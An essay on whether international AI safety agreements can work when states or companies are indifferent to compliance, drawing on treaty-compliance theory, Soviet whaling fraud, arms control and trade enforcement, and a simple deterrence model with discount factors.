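# Whether AI safety agreements can work when key actors are indifferent to compliance

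## What it means to be indifferent to an agreement

An AI safety agreement is a set of promises that states, companies or both make to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some would be treaties, which bind the states that accept them under international law. Others are voluntary pledges. The difference may matter less than it seems. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, finds that legal status has had little to do with whether past limits on weapons held. Governments have broken binding treaties, especially in wartime, while an informal arrangement to restrict missile exports has had some success.

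Such an agreement might contain several rules. A training limit would forbid developers to build a model with more than a set amount of compute (computing power, measured in chips or operations), or require them to get a licence first. A testing rule would require them to check a finished model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. An incident rule would require whoever discovered a serious failure, or the theft of a model, to notify the other members. Verification (checking whether members comply) is easier for some of these rules than for others. Large training runs need a lot of hardware, and Lamberth and Scharre list hardware restrictions and intrusive inspections among the possible ways to verify limits on AI. Incident reporting, by contrast, depends on the one member with a motive to conceal the incident.

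Some of the states and companies whose conduct matters most may refuse to sign an AI safety agreement, sign it and break it, or withdraw later. Whether the agreement could still work depends partly on what counts as working.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is behaviour that matches what an agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. Effectiveness is how far the agreement changes behaviour or solves the problem that prompted it. The legal scholar Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, prefers a narrower definition of effectiveness, observable and desired changes in behaviour, because so many factors affect a complex problem that nobody can isolate the treaty's effect on it.

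Compliance with an agreement and its effect on behaviour can each occur without the other. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed and pollution had fallen with output, not because of the treaties. According to Raustiala, many of the states that promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons had no weapons programme to give up. A rule's effect depends on how it compares with what people would have done anyway. If a cap on AI training were set above the largest model anyone plans to build, everyone would comply without changing their plans.

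A rule can change behavior even when it is often broken. Most drivers exceed speed limits, yet drive more slowly than they would without them. When Montana replaced its daytime limit in the 1990s with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months, though most of the fast drivers came from out of state. Los Angeles has never met the federal smog standard, but Raustiala reports that its days over the limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999, and thinks the law was partly responsible. So to judge whether an agreement failed, one has to compare what happened with a best guess at what would have happened without it, rather than just count breaches.

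Whaling is the stock illustration of the gap. In 1946 fifteen nations signed a convention under which a commission set catch limits. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out the managerial view of treaties, which is roughly that most breaches are not deliberate. They wrote that the convention's members "complied fully" with the quotas and that the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

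Raustiala writes that for most of the whaling convention's history, quotas were set to roughly match what the industry wanted to catch. *The New Whaling Agreements*, an account from the mid-1960s, put the previous season's catch at more than twice what the stocks could sustain, though it was smaller than the whaling countries had expected. That season, whalers killed about a third of the Antarctic's sei whales.

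The claim of full compliance is false. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham reconstructed the real catch from interviews with former whalers and Soviet industry reports that were secret until after the Cold War. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them to the International Whaling Commission. In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported only 2,710. Japan also falsified data, on a smaller scale.

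The false figures also made the rules worse. In the North Pacific, Soviet crews killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and recorded them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to steer them towards females, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted. Whaling regulation failed both because its limits would not have saved the whales even with full compliance and because one of the largest members broke them.

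### Three weapons treaties

Three weapons bans provide much of the evidence on how well agreements work with unwilling states. The bans differ in how closely compliance is checked and in which states have not joined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It prohibits developing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. According to NTI, an American security non-profit, it also requires countries to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check. The Arms Control Association counts 193 states that have bound themselves to the treaty. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and according to the OPCW (2025), Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

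The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectorate, but a party that suspects another of a violation can request consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council. Israel never signed, and Egypt signed but did not ratify. Lamberth and Scharre class the convention as a pre-emptive ban and suggest that states may find it easier to give up a weapon their armed forces do not yet rely on.

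The Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, is the newest of the three. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed it in December 1997. It took effect in March 1999. It bans producing, using, storing and transferring anti-personnel mines, which the victim sets off. Parties report on the destruction of their stocks, but no inspectors verify the reports. The United States, China and Russia never joined. Membership had reached 166 by the end of 2025, just before the first of five European states left.

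### Four kinds of difficult actor

A state can undermine an agreement secretly, openly, from outside, or by leaving it. Each is a different problem and is evidence of something different about the state.

Soviet whaling shows how much effort a country may put into cheating in secret. *A Whale of a Deception*, by Clapham and Ivashchenko, draws on the account of Yuri Mikhalev, a biologist who sailed with the fleet. He told them that the factory ships kept two logs, one for the International Whaling Commission and one with the true catch. The first whale Mikhalev saw was a Bryde's whale, killed in the Gulf of Aden. The KGB officer on board had it recorded as a sei whale, because Bryde's whales do not live in the Antarctic and the fleet was not supposed to be hunting anywhere else. One fleet commander's son was a whaling inspector, and for years the Soviet government blocked a plan to put independent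 observers on the ships. Throughout this time the Soviet Union stayed on the commission and benefited from other members' restraint. In the 1961–62 Antarctic season, it reported 18.5 percent of the total catch but took 28 percent.

Chayes and Chayes allow that a state may sign a treaty to please some audience with little intention of carrying it out, and they give human rights as an example. They think wilful breaches of any kind are infrequent. The whaling data are a reason for caution about that judgement, because a state that cheats successfully looks exactly like one that complies, and nobody published the Soviet figures until the 1990s.

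When a state breaches an agreement openly, the other members at least know its position. If it also makes a legal argument for the breach, it is not clearly indifferent to the law, whether or not the argument is sound. In July 2025 Ukraine told the other parties to the Mine Ban Treaty that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the parties rejected the move at their meeting that December and called on Ukraine to keep engaging with them. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual survey of the campaign against mines, found indications that Ukraine had used mines. Ukraine has publicly given as its reason that Russia, which is under no such ban, has used mines against it on a large scale.

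Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. A country outside the treaty doesn't violate it by laying mines, so it can't be accused of a breach and has no membership to lose. Landmine Monitor reports widespread mine use by Russia and Myanmar, and lists both, along with India and South Korea, as countries that appear to keep the capacity to produce mines. Some non-parties still show restraint. The United States never joined either, but it refrained from exporting mines for 32 years, until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

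The last possibility is that a state leaves the agreement. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), and each withdrawal took effect six months later. All five cited the threat to their security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A state that withdraws under a treaty's own terms commits no violation, as Chayes and Chayes point out, though it may weaken the treaty for those that remain. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again. Yet all five waited out the notice period when they could have begun laying mines quietly, which suggests that they were not indifferent to the legal duty, even though they were unwilling to stay bound by it.

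Companies complicate this, because a treaty creates duties between states and companies are not parties to it. Only governments test nuclear weapons, so a government that has promised not to test them in the atmosphere need only control its own conduct. Chayes and Chayes contrast this with a promise to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent, which requires power companies and drivers to change what they do. The government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, find people with the technical judgement to apply them, and pay for enforcement. AI is closer to the sulphur dioxide case, since private engineers do most of the development. An AI treaty could therefore fail because a government does not care to restrain its companies, because it tries and lacks the skill, or because a company defies it. Companies can also make pledges directly, as several leading AI developers have done, but no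 government is then obliged to back those pledges.

### Indifferent to what?

Here, an indifferent actor is a state or company for which neither legal duty nor reputation is a reason to comply. It may still be held back by the losses a breach would bring, the risk that others will discover the breach and act, or a lack of means to commit one. Realist political scientists, who explain what states do by their interests, usually count damage to reputation as one more loss. Reputation is better treated separately, because an actor that doesn't care about disgrace may still care about losing money, supplies or a war.

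The Soviet fisheries minister, Ishkov, is a very clear case of indifference. When Mikhalev and some colleagues complained to him about the illegal catches, he offered to stop the whaling the next day if they could tell him what would replace its products in the Five-Year Plan. They could not. Mikhalev said there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, and by his account Ishkov replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!" The convention gave Ishkov no reason to act, but he had a very strong reason to meet the production target because he could be dismissed over it.

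The Soviet state did care about exposure. When the ships put into foreign ports, the crew stayed on board or went ashore under escort. One captain told Mikhalev that he had orders to run over any man who jumped overboard and could not be recovered. A state takes such precautions only if it expects discovery to harm it. International observers came aboard in 1972, and the large-scale unrestricted catches ceased, although Ivashchenko and Clapham note that some fleets went on falsifying data for a few years. Few whales were left by then, which may partly explain the change, but most of the remaining fleets kept operating until the second half of the 1970s, so scarcity was not the whole explanation.

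Exposure can matter even to an actor that feels no shame or duty under a treaty, because other states may react more strongly to a breach than to the same act without a treaty. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a Cold War agreement that restricted defences against missiles. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty in place, they argue, the United States would have responded with a limited military or political move. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and damaged relations for years.

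Fear of retaliation can restrain an actor that has no regard for law. Lamberth and Scharre write that at the start of the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to reply in kind, and that the legal prohibition played no part. This kind of restraint is fragile. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off target and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin, and the London Blitz followed.

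Lacking the means to break an agreement is different, because it does not depend on what the actor wants. The post-Soviet factories that stopped polluting did so without anyone weighing whether to comply. Similarly, a developer that cannot get enough chips cannot train a very large model, however little it cares about a treaty. Preventing a breach by withholding what it requires is called denial. Deterrence instead threatens punishment, so it requires an actor that minds being punished.

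An actor that nothing could restrain would have to be unmoved by law, reputation, cost and retaliation, and also own everything it needed. Nobody has counted such actors, but they must be much rarer than governments that merely feel no obligation, and neither Ishkov's ministry nor Hitler in 1940 was one. The more realistic worry is how valuable advanced AI might seem to a government. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, which is why most states have given up chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. A government convinced that advanced AI would give it a decisive lead over its rivals might take the threat of sanctions seriously and still choose to accept them. As long as it believed that, it would behave much like an actor indifferent to sanctions, and only a lack of resources would hold it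 back.

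## The managerial view: most breaches are not deliberate

A government that means to keep an agreement can still break it, because the text is unclear or because the government lacks the people to carry it out. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, thought most treaty breaches happen this way. If they are right, an AI agreement needs clear drafting and practical help more than penalties, and indifferent actors are a small part of the problem.

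Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can prove the general claim that states tend to comply with treaties. They cite the lawyer Louis Henkin's much-repeated remark that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all the time, and add that they know of no one who has supplied evidence for it. Such evidence seems hard to produce. They ask, for example, how Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan should count against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the opposite claim, that states break treaties whenever doing so benefits them, is just as untestable. They therefore adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply, and defend it as useful to the people who write and run treaties.

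Their belief that wilful breach is uncommon rests on similarly thin evidence. They appeal to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and, in a footnote, to a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane. Keohane went through two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and the government faced a serious question of whether to keep it. The survey covers only one country, and Keohane was looking for interesting cases, not counting breaches.

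### Why a government would tend to comply

One reason is that governments have few analysts and more urgent problems than reassessing a treaty each time it applies, so they follow the rule unless something has clearly changed. Ministries also run on standing procedures. Once a treaty is part of those procedures, an official can follow it without special justification, while a colleague who proposes an outright violation has to make a strong case. Opponents of the treaty therefore tend to argue about what it means instead.

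States also tend to comply because a treaty already reflects the interests of those that negotiated it. International law binds no state without its consent, so a government can refuse a bad bargain. Chayes and Chayes add that governments partly work out their interests while negotiating. An American position on arms control had to satisfy the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA, among others, before talks with another country began. The officials who negotiated a treaty often had to run it afterwards. In the early years of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, meetings resembled a reunion of its drafters, who would have been embarrassed to break rules they had written. When breaches of a treaty are widespread, Chayes and Chayes suspect that the original bargain never suited the parties.

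Their own example of a long negotiation shows that these interests can be fragile. The United States sponsored the law of the sea talks, which lasted more than ten years, and then a new administration rejected the result.

The remaining reason is that officials, like most people, feel obliged to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes's best evidence is the effort states put into drafting. Foreign ministries would hardly argue over wording for years if they expected it to constrain nobody. They also describe the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when State Department lawyers advised that the Soviet missiles did not amount to an armed attack, so the United States could not lawfully use force without approval from the Organization of American States. Chayes and Chayes claim only that this advice contributed to President Kennedy's choice of a naval quarantine over an air strike. Abram Chayes was the department's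 legal adviser at the time, so this is partly an insider's testimony. Many international lawyers thought that even the quarantine was illegal.

Of these reasons for complying, only the sense of obligation depends on a government caring about law. An indifferent government may still comply because its ministries are too busy to keep reconsidering the treaty, or because it signed to get something the treaty offered. But lack of time is the weakest reason when the stakes are highest, because a government that sees advanced AI as the key to its security will find the time to reconsider whether to comply.

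### How a willing state ends up in breach

Chayes and Chayes name three common sources of breach: ambiguous text, limited capacity, and the time that social and economic change takes. As lawyers, they treat these as defences that an accused state might raise. If the other parties accept the defence, the conduct is not strictly a violation.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows how far a state can stretch an ambiguous term. It required each country to place its early-warning radars on the periphery of its territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. Some observers thought the earlier American silence had encouraged this. The United States also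 tested the limits of its promises by putting opaque shelters over its missile silos while modifying them, although it had agreed not to hide missile work from Soviet satellites.

Later, the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space without breaching the same treaty. It set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each planned test against an intricate set of rules. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied the rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and outsiders could not see some of the design limits that made a test lawful. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on those terms.

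Longer texts do not reliably solve this. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests was two or three pages long, while START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was the size of a telephone book. Detailed rules leave less room for interpretation, but they create loopholes, because a list of forbidden things implies that anything missing from it is allowed.

States can lack the capacity to meet even simple duties. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. Rich states can also have gaps in their export controls. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's secret nuclear programme had bought from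 suppliers in the United States and West Germany, even though both countries had the will and the means to control such exports.

A treaty may require an industry to rebuild its plants, which takes time, so a count of violators in any one year can mislead. Negotiators often respond by starting with weak duties and tightening them later. The first ozone convention, in 1985, required little more than cooperation on research and policy. The Montreal Protocol then set a 50 percent cut by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to a complete phase-out by the same date.

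### How much breach a treaty can bear

Chayes and Chayes think treaties have an "acceptable level" of compliance that falls short of perfection, much as police in most American communities tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. They argue that the parties settle this level politically, through much the same contest of interests that produced the treaty, because nobody can measure what another unit of compliance would cost or what it would be worth. With those measurements, an economist would increase spending on enforcement until the two were equal.

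They expect the required level of compliance to be higher when states rely heavily on each other's performance and would suffer badly if it failed, which is why security treaties get less latitude. In the 1970s, for example, American pressure ended South Korean and Taiwanese plans for plants to reprocess nuclear fuel, which can yield plutonium for bombs.

Even security treaties survive serious breaches. The United States protested about the Krasnoyarsk radar for years but never seriously tried to leave the ABM Treaty. The radar did not threaten the central bargain that neither side would deploy a nationwide missile defence.

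Chayes and Chayes conclude that people exaggerate the danger of free riding. They borrow the economist Mancur Olson's point that a party will keep contributing to a shared benefit, whatever the others do, if the benefit is worth more to it than its own contribution costs. But they accept that a treaty can collapse if too many members defect or one major member commits a flagrant breach.

A lawful exemption can have the same effect. In 1989 the members of the convention on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory. Any member could opt out, and if Japan, one of the biggest importers, had done so, little of the ban would have remained. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, and the members threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Japan accepted the ban, and the head of its environment agency spoke of avoiding isolation.

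This is a problem for an AI agreement, because a handful of states and companies do most of the advanced work, and each is as important as Japan was to the ivory trade. Olson's condition may fail as well. If one leading state ignores a training limit, the others get less safety from observing it and may fear falling behind, so they have less reason to comply. Chayes and Chayes do not explain how to tell in advance how many defections a treaty can withstand.

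The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was one of their examples of resilience. In 1993 they wrote that the states still outside it had not openly tested or acknowledged nuclear weapons, and that North Korea had submitted to inspection. That same year, *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* records, the governing body of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared North Korea in violation of its inspection agreement. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Antonia Chayes (2006) counted North Korea, India and Pakistan as de facto nuclear states and thought the shared belief behind arms control was eroding. The treaty is still in force, but it looks like a weaker example of resilience than it did in 1993.

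### Managing a breach instead of punishing it

In *The New Sovereignty*, published two years after their article, Chayes and Chayes argued that the usual search for treaties with "teeth" is a mistake. Governments rarely use military or economic sanctions to enforce treaties, because sanctions cost too much and are too hard to organise. Antonia Chayes later pointed to Iraq, where sanctions hurt the population without clearly changing Saddam Hussein's policies. Some trade gets through even universal sanctions, she wrote, and states struggle to keep them up for long. She doubted that targeted sanctions would stop leaders determined to build nuclear weapons, and thought the threat of invasion might push a government to build them in secret.

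The alternative is a set of routine tools. A paper on weapons treaties by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2019) covers several of them: national laws, technical and legal assistance, reporting and verification. Reporting is often poor, and other members usually tolerate this unless the treaty depends on the figures. The Montreal Protocol depended on them, so its members and secretariat worked hard to get them. It was also the first treaty to give developing countries significant money towards the extra costs of compliance.

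According to Antonia Chayes, verification is meant to deter states that might cheat and reassure those that comply. During the Cold War, American and Soviet crews opened missile silo roofs when a satellite was due overhead so that the other side could see the missiles were still there.

International courts can settle disputes only if the states involved consent, so the parties mostly have to work them out among themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union had a standing committee for complaints under their arms treaties. Antonia Chayes read its classified minutes and found that in the Reagan years the meetings consisted largely of accusations. She still thought the continuing dialogue was the most valuable part of the committee's work.

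The system relies on persuasion. When others question a state's conduct, it has to give reasons, which they examine in public and in private. They can clarify the text if it was unclear, and offer money or expertise if the state lacked either. Once its excuses run out, the state must either conform or openly flout the rule, which Chayes and Chayes call "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state". The Soviet Union insisted for years that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove it.

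On this view, the likelihood of discovery can deter a breach even without formal punishment, because the government would have to defend itself to states whose cooperation it needs. *The New Sovereignty* argues that the main pressure to comply comes from a state's need to remain a member in good standing of the organisations through which states manage their common affairs. Antonia Chayes suggests that inspectors' presence in Iraq until 1998 may have contributed to Saddam Hussein's decision to get rid of his banned weapons. But she thinks that during the Cold War, the nuclear weapons themselves deterred both sides far more than verification did.

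Persuasion alone probably does not explain these successes, because each accused state stood to lose more than its reputation. The United States tied progress on future arms agreements to resolving the Krasnoyarsk dispute. Japan faced possible trade sanctions over ivory, as it had when it agreed to a temporary halt to whaling. Iraq had just lost a war. This is consistent with Chayes and Chayes, who accept coercion in flagrant cases, but it means their examples cannot show that argument alone would move an indifferent actor.

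### When the breach is deliberate

The managerial process is meant to separate the few wilful violators from everyone else. This remains useful when some members are cheating, because the others can reserve burdensome measures for the cheats. Antonia Chayes similarly argues that the chemical weapons treaty leaves the United States exposed to cheats, non-members and terrorists, but that cooperative inspection shortens the list of suspects.

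The process cannot make a violator care about compliance. If a government openly flouts a rule, persuasion produces only a public record of the breach. If it prefers to cheat in secret, its reports may be worthless, as the Soviet whaling figures were. Long negotiations are also riskier with AI. Years of argument over one radar did little harm, but a developer could finish a forbidden training run while diplomats were still discussing what the limit meant.

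The theory's most promising example for dealing with unwilling actors is the regulation of oil tankers. From 1954, a treaty limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea with their ballast water. Captains were hard to monitor on the open ocean, and stricter limits brought only modest improvement. In 1978 the members changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks on every new tanker, which kept the oil and water apart. The tanks were costly, but shipping authorities could easily check for them. Compliance came close to 100 percent, and the new ships discharged almost no oil. The rule worked without changing how captains felt about pollution, partly because a captain with separate tanks had no oily ballast to dump.

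### A willing government without inspectors

The rest of the theory is most useful for members that want to comply. Suppose a government signs a limit on training compute in good faith. It has to know what counts as a training run. Developers train models in stages, and may use one model's output to train another. If each stage counts separately, a company could stay under the limit at every stage and still use far more compute in total. The government might approve this, believing it was allowed, while its treaty partners regarded it as cheating.

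Existing treaties have ways to handle such questions. The International Monetary Fund's governing board can interpret the fund's founding agreement, and many treaties put technical matters in an annex that members can change by vote. An AI agreement could use both methods to update its definitions without new ratification. It would probably need frequent updates, since START spread its cuts over seven years and a compute limit could be out of date long before that.

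The government would also need people who can examine a data centre's records and tell a large training run from ordinary use. Few governments have many such people. Punishing a government for this shortage would not fix it, but other members could pay to train inspectors or lend their own, much as the Montreal Protocol's members helped countries that could not comply alone.

A government's response to an offer of help would also be evidence of its intentions, since a government that only lacks inspectors has good reason to accept, while one that is hiding a training run has reason to refuse. But refusal would not prove bad faith. The United States had pushed for intrusive inspections of chemical plants, yet it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention with 28 conditions that Senator Jesse Helms had demanded. They included a right to refuse short-notice "challenge" inspections on national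 security grounds and a ban on taking samples out of the country. Antonia Chayes attributes American resistance to inspection partly to fears for trade secrets, and writes that Russia and South Korea copied the uncooperative behaviour. AI companies have valuable secrets too, so a government that intended to comply might still keep inspectors out.

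## The enforcement view: demanding agreements need punishment

States comply with most of their treaties, and other members seldom punish violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted both findings but thought the managerial school had drawn the wrong lesson from them. They argued that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require little. If so, the record of existing treaties is a poor guide to an AI agreement that would require governments to give up something they badly want.

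### The orchestra that plays easy pieces

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary school board member who supported cuts to music teaching. She wants to know whether the cuts did harm, so she goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that kept its budget, and counts the mistakes. The orchestras play about equally well, though hers have had 75 percent fewer rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsing is a waste of money. But orchestras that rehearse less tend to choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, to avoid embarrassment. She can't judge the cuts by counting mistakes unless she also accounts for how hard the pieces were.

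Governments choose their treaties in much the same way. They rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to keep breaking. High compliance could therefore mean that states keep whatever they promise, even without the threat of punishment, or that they promise only what they would do without it. Because of this selection problem, compliance figures alone can't show whether states would keep a harder treaty without punishment.

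Telling the two apart requires a measure of difficulty. Downs and colleagues use depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. Researchers have to estimate what states would have done, either from their position when they signed or from the trend in the years before. A treaty that halves tariffs looks deep by the first method but shallow by the second if tariffs were already falling that fast. Downs and colleagues call both estimates crude.

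They think that the Montreal Protocol, a favourite example of the managerial school, was shallow. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before ratification, and they cite the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the protocol codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make. In 1990 members agreed to a complete phase-out, which was considerably more demanding.

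Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, also doubted that unclear wording and weak capacity are as innocent as Chayes and Chayes believed. Negotiators may leave a term vague because they could not agree on it, or because the vagueness could later help them excuse a breach. Governments also decide how much money and attention to devote to carrying out a treaty. If other members respond to a breach by sending money, states that now comply may conclude that compliance is not urgent. Offering to pay for a government's AI inspectors carries this risk, although a government that really lacks them still needs the help.

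Punishment can be important even when it is rare, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. Even when governments settle a dispute through friendly negotiation, they may be influenced by the formal penalties they would face if the talks failed, much as a plea bargain depends on the prospect of a trial.

### Why deeper agreements need heavier punishment

Suppose two countries would both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain even more if it kept its own tariff high while the other cut. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sign a treaty to cut tariffs, each government is tempted to cheat, partly because the industries it protects reward it politically. The other can deter cheating by threatening to respond by suspending the treaty for some time.

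Some treaties need no enforcement because no country gains by breaking them alone, such as those that set a common procedure for emergencies at sea. Downs claims only that deeper agreements generally need stronger enforcement where countries would gain by cheating. He does not say how many treaties are of each kind.

In a numerical example by Downs and colleagues, two countries each set a tariff of 100 percent without an agreement, and a treaty cuts both tariffs by the same proportion. Each government has a discount factor of 0.95, meaning it values a benefit in the next period at 0.95 of the same benefit now, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds only if violation would bring two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, and even the threat of never cooperating again can support a cut of at most 37.19 percent.

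The reasoning applies well beyond tariffs. Let *G* be what a state gains from one period of cheating, and let *L* be what it loses in each period of punishment, compared with the treaty continuing. If *d* is the discount factor, a loss in the next period counts as *d* × *L* today, a loss in the period after that as *d*² × *L*, and so on. When punishment lasts *T* periods, cheating does not pay if

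*G* ≤ *L* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ᵀ).

With *d* at 0.95, the sum in brackets is 0.95 for one period of punishment, 1.85 for two, and 19 for endless punishment. In the tariff example, one period is too short to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut and two are enough, so the gain from cheating must be between 0.95 and 1.85 times the loss from one period of punishment. At a cut of 37.19 percent, the gain is 19 times the loss. Deeper cuts also increase the treaty's benefits, and therefore the loss from punishment, but the gain from cheating grows faster. The figures depend on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose and are not predictions about real tariffs.

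A penalty deters cheating only if it outweighs what the cheat gains, so one that fully compensated the victim might still be too small if the cheat had gained more than the victim lost. Punishment also need not resemble the offence. A government would not pollute its own rivers to punish a neighbour for pollution, but it could withhold a loan or break off talks on another subject. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) describes a similar way to enforce law without physical force, by denying the disobedient the benefits of cooperation and membership. This can work on a government that feels no duty to obey, as long as it wants those benefits.

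### When the future counts for little

Punishment deters much less when the discount factor is lower. With *d* at 0.5, the sum is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which never exceeds 1 however long the punishment lasts. If the gain from one period of cheating is larger than the loss from one period of punishment, making the punishment longer will not deter cheating. Even the 5 percent tariff cut would fail unless the gain from cheating were at the very bottom of its possible range. The value of 0.5 is an illustration, not an estimate of how much any government or company discounts the future.

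A government might discount the future heavily because its leaders expect to lose office, as the Soviet fisheries minister expected to if whale production fell. It might also expect its rivals to lose the power to punish it. Fearon (1998) explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that threats of retaliation deter cheating only if states care enough about later payoffs and think they are likely enough to keep dealing with each other. A government that expects an early and decisive lead in AI may reject the second condition, believing that nobody will be able to punish it once it is ahead. The value of that lead also makes *G* larger. The government could be wrong about all this, but deterrence depends on what it believes when it decides whether to cheat.

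Such an actor is hard but not impossible to deter, because other members can make each period of punishment more severe. If punishment is endless, the loss in each period need only be a nineteenth of the gain from cheating when *d* is 0.95, but must equal the whole gain when *d* is 0.5. For an AI developer, the size of the loss would depend on what the other members could take away, such as chips or customers. Punishment would have to begin early, while the others still had something to withhold.

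A long view of the future makes a treaty easier to enforce, but it can also make the treaty harder to conclude. In Fearon's model, states bargain over the terms of an agreement in a separate stage before enforcing it. The longer they expect the terms to bind them, the more reason each has to hold out for better ones, which delays agreement. By the same logic, a government that quickly accepts the terms of an AI treaty may not expect to be bound by them for long.

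### What states did in arms control and trade

Downs and colleagues looked for deep agreements without strong enforcement among the arms treaties that the United States had signed since 1945, and found few. If strong enforcement were unnecessary, one would expect many. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers. The United States was not building any at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. Both could add submarine missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent by 1985. Neither government had to change its plans much to comply.

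Some later treaties were much deeper. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) eliminated a class of missiles in Europe. The START treaty of 1991 cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 percent and their warheads by 40 percent. Neither provided for punishment. Downs and colleagues suggest that these cuts may look deeper than they were, because the political system that had built the Soviet weapons was disappearing. This is plausible for START, signed a few months before the Soviet Union broke up, but less plausible for INF, signed four years before. One could also use the same argument to dismiss almost any counterexample. Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements without enforcement exist, and claim only that many important future ones will need it.

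Downs's broad definition of enforcement adds to the difficulty. Downs counts any expected reaction to cheating as enforcement, whether or not the treaty mentions it. For example, if one side had cheated on INF, the other could have rebuilt its own missiles. This definition is reasonable, since a government deciding whether to cheat will think about all the consequences. But it makes a deep agreement with no enforcement very hard to find, and Downs admits that the theory is difficult to test.

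The clearest support from arms control comes from the Washington naval treaty of the early 1920s, which limited the great powers' warships. Downs and colleagues report that scholars consider it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever written, and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers came close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Some disputes arose because the treaty did not define a naval base, but the shipbuilding violations were harder to blame on confusion. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's breaches, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected. Better monitoring would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on the findings.

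International trade rules became stricter over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used the agreement's sanctions only once. The United States breached the rules by restricting sugar imports, and Japan did so by restricting beef and citrus imports. Pressure from domestic producers explains such breaches better than inability to comply does. The negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 lowered many more barriers and made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues think governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without the stronger enforcement.

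Even that procedure depended on the consent of the WTO's strongest members. The United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and in December 2019 the appeals body became unable to take new cases.

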